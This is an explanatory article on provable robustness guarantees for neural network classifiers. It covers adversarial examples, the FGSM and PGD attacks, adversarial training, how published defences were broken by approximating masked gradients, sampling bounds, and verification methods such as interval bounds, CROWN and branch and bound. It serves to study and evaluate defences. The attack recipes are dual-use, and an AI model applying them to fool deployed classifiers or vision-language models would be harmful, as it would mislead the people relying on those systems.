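# Context-independent robustness guarantees for deep learning and their practical limits

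## What a robustness guarantee says

A robustness guarantee for a neural network is a proven statement that the network's output stays the same when its input changes by no more than a stated amount. Researchers began looking for such guarantees in the 2010s, after several groups had shown that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. Many of the defences proposed in response failed against better attacks. A guarantee avoids this problem because it covers every change within the limit, including changes that no existing attack would find.

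Researchers usually state these guarantees without specifying where the network will run, what data it will receive or how people will use its output. This makes results easy to compare, but it also means that a proof doesn't fully cover any particular use of the network. How much it leaves uncovered depends on what the proof establishes and assumes.

### Classifiers, scores and adversarial examples

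A classifier assigns an input $x$ to one of $C$ fixed classes. The input is a list of numbers (for a colour image, three brightness values per pixel). The network computes one score per class, $F_1(x), \dots, F_C(x)$, and the predicted class $f(x)$ is the one with the highest score. The margin over another class is the predicted class's score minus that class's score. If the input changes, the prediction stays the same as long as every margin stays positive.

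An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier err. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They then computed the gradient of the network's cost function $J$, a measure of how wrong its output is, with respect to the image. The gradient shows, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it makes the output worse. They moved every number by the same small amount, $\epsilon = 0.007$, in the harmful direction:

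$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprint in the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*. The change is about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, but slightly too small for such a file to store, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out. The demonstration therefore relied on writing numbers directly into the network's input, which someone standing in front of a camera can't do.

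A small change to each number in an image can have a large effect because the image contains so many numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear score, $w^\top x$. Moving each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. GoogLeNet takes about 150,000 numbers per image, so changing each by 0.007 in this way would raise a linear score by roughly a thousand times the average size of a weight.

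The weakness persists in current systems. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that a model's answer changed from "a military tank" to "an ambulance" even though the image looked the same. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques more than a decade old to mislead commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

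### The perturbation set and local robustness

To prove anything about slight changes, one has to say which changes count. The perturbation set is the set of altered inputs that a guarantee covers. In most research it contains every input within a fixed distance of the original, and that distance is the radius, written $\epsilon$ or $r$. The distance itself comes from an $\ell_p$ norm, a way to measure the size of a change $\delta = x' - x$:

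- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

With only two coordinates, the $\ell_\infty$ set is a square and the $\ell_2$ set is a circle, but on real images they allow very different changes. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, each stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 allows every number to move by 8 of the 255 brightness steps. If all of them do, the change has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. That is about twelve times another common choice, an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, so the $\ell_2$ set excludes this change. However, it allows a single number to move by 36 steps, which the $\ell_\infty$ set excludes. At commonly reported radii, a guarantee for one set therefore gives no direct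 guarantee for the other.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, trace the small radius to a simple aim, which was to admit only changes that people cannot perceive. If a person would give both pictures the same label, the classifier should too. The formal definition captures this for one input at a time. A classifier $f$ is locally robust at $x$ with radius $\epsilon$ if

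$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad f(x') = f(x).$$

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, turn this condition into a minimisation. For the correct class $y$ and each rival class $j$, find the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$\min_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon} \; F_y(x') - F_j(x')$$

If this minimum is positive for every rival, no permitted change can alter the prediction. For a linear classifier, the minimum can be calculated by hand. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is $3x_1 - 4x_2 + b$, which equals 1.4 at the input in question. The worst $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\epsilon$ lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by $\epsilon$ each. This lowers the margin by $7\epsilon$, so the prediction is safe for any radius below 0.2. The worst $\ell_2$ change points opposite the weight vector and lowers the margin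 by $5\epsilon$, so the prediction is safe for any $\ell_2$ radius below 0.28. A deep network has no such closed formula, and much of the research in this field is about bounding the minimum instead.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) defines $r^*$ as the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the network places in a different class. A proof of robustness up to some radius gives a lower bound on $r^*$, while an adversarial example at some distance gives an upper bound and refutes any claim of robustness at that distance. The overview *When to Trust AI* (2023) uses these two bounds to explain safe radii.

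### Certificates and verifiers

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the perturbation set, either with certainty, if the method is deterministic, or with a fixed probability of error, if it is probabilistic. Probabilistic methods rely on random sampling and can certify an input that is not robust, though researchers usually keep the chance of that to 0.1% or less. Both kinds of certificate concern only stability. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a network can be confidently wrong at $x$ and still have a valid certificate there.

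A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a network. It is sound if it never reports a false property as true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if it can prove every true property. For local robustness, this means it settles each case with either a proof or a counterexample. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to certify an input, an adversarial example may exist, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose.

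The worst-case running time of known complete methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. The annual competition for these programs therefore sets a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance as a network, a property and a timeout. Even a verifier that is complete in theory leaves some instances unresolved within that limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

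### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Each certificate applies to a single input, so researchers summarise certificates over a test set. Standard accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and on which it is also locally robust at radius $\epsilon$. Researchers usually cannot compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, so they use two measurable figures in its place.

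Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a certifier proves robust. For $n$ labelled inputs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a certifier $C_\epsilon$ that returns 1 when it succeeds, it is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } C_\epsilon(x_i) = 1 \right].$$

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after someone has tried a given set of attacks. A sound certifier can miss robust inputs but never adds false ones, so the certified figure can only be too low. An attack can miss adversarial examples but never invents them, so the figure under attack can only be too high. Hence

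$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust} \;\le\; \text{standard accuracy.}$$

(With probabilistic certificates, the first inequality carries their small chance of error.)

The closer certified accuracy is to accuracy under attack, the more precisely the two figures bound robust accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report results for networks that they trained with certification in mind. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, one of these networks had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack (a widely used collection of attacks) and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its robust accuracy on the test images lies within a band less than one percentage point wide. Robustness at this radius came with lower standard accuracy, and the network classified only 53.69% of the unaltered images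 correctly.

By contrast, they trained another network on adversarial examples alone, without regard to certification, and at the smaller radius of 2/255 it kept 72.41% accuracy under attack. They put its certified accuracy at about zero, because the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may be very robust, or better attacks may exist. Its certifiable counterpart scored 68.39% under attack and 65.08% certified. These numbers don't show which network resists small changes better, but only the certifiable one comes with a useful proof.

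A test-set score supports conclusions about new inputs only under further conditions, which Mangal and colleagues set out in a theorem. Suppose that inputs with different true labels always lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart, and that no change within $\epsilon$ alters an input's true label. Then, however an attacker bounded by $\epsilon$ alters inputs drawn from a distribution, the network's expected accuracy on the altered inputs is at least its certified accuracy on that distribution. This holds because, wherever the network was correct and certified on the original input, neither its output nor the true label changes, so it is also correct on the altered input. A finite test set only estimates certified accuracy on the distribution, but standard statistics bound the error. With 10,000 independently drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true certified accuracy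 is no more than about 1.2 percentage points below the measured one. All of this assumes that the unaltered inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test images.

### What "independent of deployment context" means

A network's deployment context consists of the inputs it receives in use, the attacker, the hardware and software that run it, the surrounding system and the purpose it serves. A certificate is independent of part of this context. The definition of local robustness covers every $x'$ within the radius, however an attacker might find it. A certificate therefore holds against every present and future attack algorithm, even if the attacker knows all the network's weights and has unlimited computing power, because it proves that no input within the radius changes the predicted class.

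Attack results, by contrast, depend on the attack used. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacks steered Phi-3.5-Vision to a chosen wrong answer only about 2% of the time, against more than 45% for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger perturbation radii. The lower rate may mean that Phi-3.5-Vision is more robust or that the attack suits it poorly. A certificate would remove that ambiguity for the inputs and changes it covers.

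A robustness guarantee depends on a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can change, know and aim for. Cullen and colleagues warn that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more security than a certificate provides. The proof covers only one set of weights, one model of arithmetic, one input, one perturbation set and one property. A reported score also applies only to the test set used.

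| Fixed item | Question in deployment |
|---|---|
| Weights | Has anyone retrained, fine-tuned or compressed the network since the proof? |
| Arithmetic | Do the hardware and software in use compute the function that the verifier analysed? |
| Input | Does a certificate exist for the input that has just arrived, or only for stored test images? |
| Perturbation set | Can an attacker, a camera or the weather change the input in ways the set leaves out? |
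| Property | Is an unchanged prediction what the surrounding system needs? |
| Test set (for a score) | Do the inputs in use resemble the ones behind the reported percentage? |

Programs differ in how they round numbers, so Ladner and colleagues, who run the verification competition, check every counterexample in one fixed software environment. They acknowledge that cases very close to a class boundary may give different results in other environments.

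A certificate for a stored photograph does not extend to the next photograph a camera takes. One remedy is to certify each input during use. Mangal and colleagues describe a system that returns the network's prediction when the certifier succeeds on the input and otherwise abstains. If an attacker has changed the input by at most $\epsilon$, the original lies within $\epsilon$ of the input received, so a successful certificate shows that the network would have given the original the same label. The certifier must be fast enough to run on every input, and the operator needs a plan for when the system abstains.

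The property is easy to overlook because several different conditions go by the name of robustness. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared some of them on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing:

- Under classification robustness, the true class keeps the highest score throughout the perturbation set.
- Under standard robustness, the list of scores moves by no more than a fixed distance $\delta$.
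- Under Lipschitz robustness, the scores move by no more than a constant times the size of the input change, however small that change is.

For the network trained with the Lipschitz condition in its objective, a verifier proved standard robustness for 100% of the test images it checked, classification robustness for 34.0% and Lipschitz robustness for none. An image can have stable scores and still fail the classification test, either because its top scores are so close that a small change reorders them or because the network misclassified it from the start. Someone who read only that the network was "100% robust" would not know which condition the verifier had proved. There is also no general method for choosing the condition. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) ranks the choice of properties among the hardest and least discussed problems in the field, and treats it as specific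 to each domain.

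## Evidence from attacks and from sampling

Most of what researchers know about the robustness of large networks comes from testing them on altered inputs rather than from proofs. One approach is to search for the most harmful change, and another is to draw changes at random and count the failures. The two approaches support very different conclusions.

### Projected gradient attacks

The attack that turned a panda into a gibbon took a single step of full size $\epsilon$. The network's cost function, also called its loss, doesn't rise in a straight line, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, takes many small steps instead:

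1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every number in the image by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means resetting any number that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
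5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

If $\Pi$ stands for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y) \right) \right).$$

Suppose one brightness value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the radius is 8 and $\alpha$ is 2. The value may then range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the attack moves it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection then reduces it to 108.

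### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses such attacks to harden a network. The training program attacks each batch of images, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked versions. This amounts to a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

The inner part searches for the most harmful change to each image, and the outer part for the weights that keep the average resulting loss low. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

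If training could solve the inner maximization exactly, a low loss on an image would certify the prediction. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the maximum loss over the perturbation set is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, then $p$ stays above one half throughout the set and no permitted change can alter the prediction. However, PGD returns only the worst change it finds, and Brau and colleagues point out that the loss there is a lower bound on the true maximum. Training can reduce this bound while the true maximum stays high, so a proof would need an upper bound.

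The difference can be very large. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the fast single-step attack. At a radius of 8/255, it classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly but had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. It had learned to resist one method of finding adversarial examples, but other methods could still find them. A network trained with an improved single-step method kept 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

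### How published defences failed

An attack that follows gradients needs useful gradients, and a defence can spoil them without removing any adversarial examples. For example, it can round the input, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, or add randomness, which changes the gradient from one run to the next. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. They replaced steps that blocked the gradient with smooth approximations when computing it, and averaged the gradient over many runs when a defence added randomness.

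Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) made it routine to test defences against strong attacks. It combines four attacks that need no tuning for each new defence, including Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, and improved versions of PGD. When Croce and Hein ran it on published defences, nearly all were weaker than originally reported.

AutoAttack is now the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks 98 defended networks on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score between 0.00% and 1.35% there, hardly better than an undefended network. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scores 44.04%. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude defences with zero gradients, random steps or an optimisation loop. Such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network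 much more robust, although some of them come with proofs.

Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness. Three entries on the leaderboard add a component to an existing robust network, and further attacks lowered the score of each:

| Added component | Original network | With component, under AutoAttack | With component, after further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
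| MeanSparse, on an earlier network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three components seemed to help, but every network ended up scoring lower than the one it was built on. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and the successful attack again approximated the gradient through that step. Evaluators attacked the Neural ODE network with adversarial images computed on the original network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse's superseded accuracy of 75.28% and ranks it as the most robust network. Since then, strong claims for language model defences have also been followed by stronger attacks.

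### The best results and the limits of scale

After these corrections, Bartoldson and colleagues' network leads RobustBench at 73.71%. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported what appears to be the highest published figure, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their network also classified 95.76% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy under attack is about twice the 36.69% of the certifiable network that Melis and colleagues trained for the same radius, but that accuracy is not proven.

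Both leading networks used adversarial training with millions of synthetic images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training on so few tends to overfit, so robustness on the test set falls even as the training loss improves. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe synthetic images from diffusion models, a type of image generator, as arguably the most effective remedy so far. They improved results further by training the classifier's internal features to match the generator's.

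Networks with this kind of robustness are still less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared defended CIFAR-10 networks with undefended ones of the same or similar design and found an average gap of 7.59 percentage points.

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how much larger networks and datasets would help. They trained WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

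$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, of which only $B$ and $E$ vary with the quality of the synthetic images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images.

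Their best network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Using compute more efficiently helps a little. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, against 70.69% for an earlier one with 267 million parameters and the same training compute.

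The forecast extends the fitted curve across about nine orders of magnitude and is based on a single family of networks. Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer instead and gained just over one percentage point with 50 million synthetic images, compared with the 300 million that Bartoldson and colleagues used. Other designs may therefore follow a better curve, but a gain of this size leaves most of the gap to 90%.

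Some of the remaining errors come from the test itself. Three members of Bartoldson's team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Based on their answers, the team classed 727 as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding these images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people classified all the other attacked test images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

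This is close to the predicted plateau, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the study had only three human participants and the attack targeted the network rather than people. The invalid images also matter for guarantees, because the theorem from Mangal and colleagues assumes that no permitted change alters an input's true label. At 8/255, that assumption fails for some CIFAR-10 images.

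### Guarantees from random trials

Sampling answers a different question: how often does a random change cause an error? Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of an input $x$ with correct class $y$ as

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ f(x + \delta) = y \right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a chosen distribution of changes, such as uniform noise within the radius. Anyone who can run the network can bound this probability. Suppose that a tester draws 3,000 independent changes and the network classifies every altered image correctly. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

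$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.0497.$$

If a network's failure rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent random trials would be less than 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The number of trials needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the image, so the method takes far less computation than complete verification. Lower failure rates take more trials to establish. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

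None of this limits an attacker, who needs only one failure and can search for it. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each stored in 8 bits. If each number can change by up to 8 in either direction, there are $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$, possible images. If a model failed on 0.1% of them, about $10^{3777}$ would be adversarial examples.

A linear score shows why random trials miss these examples. Suppose that all 3,072 weights have the same size $m$. The worst change of size $\epsilon$ then lowers the margin by $3072\,\epsilon m$. Under uniform random noise, the coordinates' effects mostly cancel, and the change in margin has a standard deviation of only $32\,\epsilon m$. An image with a margin of $320\,\epsilon m$ would fail in fewer than one in $10^{21}$ random trials, but an attacker could change its prediction with little more than a tenth of the permitted radius.

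Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, extend this kind of test from one image to a whole distribution of images. Their measure, tower robustness, is the probability that the network is correct when one draws a random image and then a random change to it. For each test image, they use an exact binomial test, which generalises the calculation above to runs with some failures. The test decides whether at most a share $\kappa$ of the changes cause errors, with a chance $\alpha$ of a wrong decision. If a share $q$ of images pass, tower robustness is at least

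$$(1 - \kappa) \, \frac{q - \alpha}{1 + \alpha}.$$

The fraction accounts for images that passed by luck, and the factor $1 - \kappa$ accounts for the remaining failures around images that passed correctly. Because $q$ comes from a finite test set, it also has some sampling error.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest lower bound was just over 90.6%, for a network trained to reduce its loss on the most harmful of a set of random changes. A network with PGD adversarial training came second, at slightly above 80%. With $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ both at the default of 0.1, the bound can't exceed about 74% even if every image passes, so the reported figures must come from stricter settings.

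This ranking differs from the usual pattern in *PRBench*, which compares 13 training methods across 229 networks. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved robustness to random changes more than methods designed for that purpose, and that it also improved robustness to attacks. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images. That may explain part of Mu and Lim's result, because their measure also counts images that the network misclassifies before any change.

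### When random failure is the right concern

Attacks can't prove robustness. They are still enough to expose weak defences and to compare networks under equal effort, but a better attack can lower the score at any time. A sampling bound doesn't have this weakness, since it makes no claim about attackers. It holds for changes drawn in the same way as the trials. (Randomized smoothing also relies on random draws, but uses them to build a new classifier with a guarantee against attackers.)

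Sampling therefore suits deployments where nobody chooses the disturbance, such as a production-line camera subject to sensor noise. The trials need to resemble the real disturbances, because a bound for independent noise on every pixel gives little information about errors caused by a smeared lens. The operator must also be able to tolerate some failures, and even a low failure rate can produce many errors. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 108 wrong answers an hour.

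The random failure rate is the wrong measure for a malware filter or a face-recognition lock, because someone gains from an error and has time to look for one. Strong attacks are the minimum test for such systems. Ruling out the failures that those attacks miss requires a bound that covers the whole perturbation set.

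## Proofs that bound a network's outputs

A verifier tries to rule out every failure in a perturbation set by finding a positive lower bound on the margin over the whole set. A bounding method passes the entire set through the network layer by layer, computing a region guaranteed to contain every possible result, whereas an attack or a random trial evaluates the network at one input at a time. This region is usually larger than the true set of results, and methods differ mainly in how much larger it is and how long they take to compute it.

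### A network with two neurons

Most networks that researchers verify alternate between affine layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add constants, and ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative numbers with zero, so $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Affine layers are easy to analyse. ReLUs are harder because the network follows a different formula on each side of the kink at zero.

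A very small network is enough to show how the methods work. It has two inputs and two neurons, and its margin is

$$m = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) - 0.4.$$

At the input $(1, 0.5)$ the neurons receive $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = 0.5$, so the margin is $0.6$. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, so that the perturbation set is an $\ell_\infty$ ball.

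This example can be solved by hand. When $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, both neurons pass their inputs on unchanged and the margin simplifies to $2x_2 - 0.4$, which reaches zero when $x_2$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. When $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, the second neuron outputs zero and the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.4$, which is always higher than the lowest margin in the first case. The true radius is therefore 0.3. A network with thousands of neurons has far too many such cases to list, so a verifier needs a systematic method.

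### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, stores a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network. Let $\mu$ be the midpoints of the ranges entering an affine layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, and let $\rho$ be their half-widths. The ranges leaving the layer have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \rho' = |W|\,\rho,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then turns a range $[l, u]$ into $[\mathrm{relu}(l), \mathrm{relu}(u)]$. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

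In the example, both inputs have half-width $\epsilon$ and every weight in the first layer is 1 or −1, so each neuron's input has half-width $2\epsilon$:

$$z_1 \in [1.5 - 2\epsilon,\ 1.5 + 2\epsilon], \qquad z_2 \in [0.5 - 2\epsilon,\ 0.5 + 2\epsilon].$$

The lowest margin that these ranges allow combines the lowest $z_1$ with the highest $z_2$:

$$m \ge (1.5 - 2\epsilon) - (0.5 + 2\epsilon) - 0.4 = 0.6 - 4\epsilon.$$

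Intervals therefore certify radii below 0.15, half of the true value. They allow the lowest $z_1$ and the highest $z_2$ to occur together, which is impossible because the first requires the smallest $x_1$ and the second requires the largest. Computing a separate range for each neuron's input loses the information that both depend on the same $x_1$. In a deep network this loss recurs at every layer, and the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

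### Linear relaxation

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) preserve the connection between neurons by bounding each one with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a neuron's input is never negative within the perturbation set, the neuron is active and its ReLU changes nothing. If the input is never positive, the neuron is inactive and outputs zero. Both cases are exactly linear. Only an unstable neuron, whose input can have either sign, needs an approximation. If its input ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

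$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid. The verifier then works backwards from the margin:

1. Find a range $[l, u]$ for the input of every neuron, using the same method on the earlier layers.
2. Replace each ReLU in the formula for the margin with a line. Use the lower line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the upper line where it has a negative one, so that the result can only be too low.
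3. Substitute the affine layer that feeds those neurons, and repeat until the formula contains only the network's inputs.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function $a^\top x + c$ over the perturbation set. For an $\ell_\infty$ set around $x_0$, the minimum is $a^\top x_0 + c - \epsilon \|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $a$.

The last step is the calculation that settles a linear classifier by hand.

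For radii up to 0.25, both neurons in the example stay active. The substitution gives $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) - 0.4 = 2x_2 - 0.4$, where $x_1$ cancels. The bound is then $0.6 - 2\epsilon$, which is exact.

When $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.25, the second neuron becomes unstable. At $\epsilon = 0.29$ its input ranges from −0.08 to 1.08, and the upper line is about $0.931\,(z_2 + 0.08)$. Subtracting this line instead of the true ReLU gives a lowest margin of −0.02, although the true minimum is +0.02. The bound in this range is $0.85 - 3\epsilon$, so linear relaxation certifies radii up to about 0.283, slightly short of 0.3.

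| Radius | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.27 | −0.48 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.29 | −0.56 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.31 | −0.64 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

A later version called α-CROWN uses gradients, much as training does, to search for the slopes $\alpha$ that give the highest bound. It can't improve the bound here, because the unstable neuron has a negative coefficient, so the method uses only its upper line. Any method that approximates each neuron separately has such limits, which is why verifiers that aim for completeness add a search.

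### Branch and bound

An unstable neuron causes trouble only because its input might have either sign. Branch and bound considers the two signs as separate cases:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current set. If it is positive, this part of the set is safe.
2. Otherwise, look for an actual counterexample, for instance with a projected gradient attack. If one turns up, the property is false and the search ends.
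3. If neither step settles the matter, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into one branch where its input is at least zero and another where it is at most zero.
4. Repeat on each branch. The property is true once every branch has a positive bound.

The neuron is exactly linear within each branch, so the approximation error it caused disappears. At $\epsilon = 0.29$, splitting the example on $z_2$ completes the proof. In the branch with $z_2 \ge 0$, the margin is $2x_2 - 0.4$, which is at least $2(0.21) - 0.4 = 0.02$. In the branch with $z_2 \le 0$, the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.4$, which is at least $0.71 + 0.21 - 0.4 = 0.52$. At $\epsilon = 0.31$, the first branch contains the input $(1, 0.19)$, where the margin is −0.02. This input is a counterexample, so the verifier can report that the property is false.

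The bound of 0.52 was computed without the condition that defines its branch, $z_2 \le 0$. It is reached at $x_1 = 0.71$ and $x_2 = 0.21$, where $z_2 = 0.5$ violates that condition. β-CROWN uses such conditions while keeping bound propagation fast. Where $z_2 \le 0$, adding $\beta z_2$ to the margin $m$ cannot raise it, for any $\beta \ge 0$. A lower bound on $m + \beta z_2$ over the whole perturbation set is therefore also a lower bound on $m$ within the branch. With $\beta = 1$, the sum is $2x_1 - 0.4$, and the bound rises from 0.52 to 1.02. In larger problems, such an improvement can verify a branch that would otherwise need further splits.

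If the search splits every unstable neuron, each remaining piece is a linear problem that a standard solver can settle exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. However, $k$ unstable neurons can produce $2^k$ pieces, which is more than a million for 20 neurons. Verifiers are useful in practice because tight bounds usually close most branches early. For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the range of an input instead of a neuron. That works poorly for images, which have thousands of inputs.

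### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification of a ReLU network means deciding whether any input violates a given property. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex, proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed violation by running the network on it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, and it is just as hard.

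The reason is that a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A neuron computing

$$\mathrm{relu}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$$

outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. An input such as 0.5 would be neither true nor false, so the network also needs the penalty $x_i - \mathrm{relu}(2x_i - 1)$ for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Proving that the sum stays positive for all inputs between 0 and 1, which is an $\ell_\infty$ set of radius 0.5 around the point with every coordinate at 0.5, amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

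*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for any input region that contains an open set. Slightly randomising the weights doesn't remove the difficulty either, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026).

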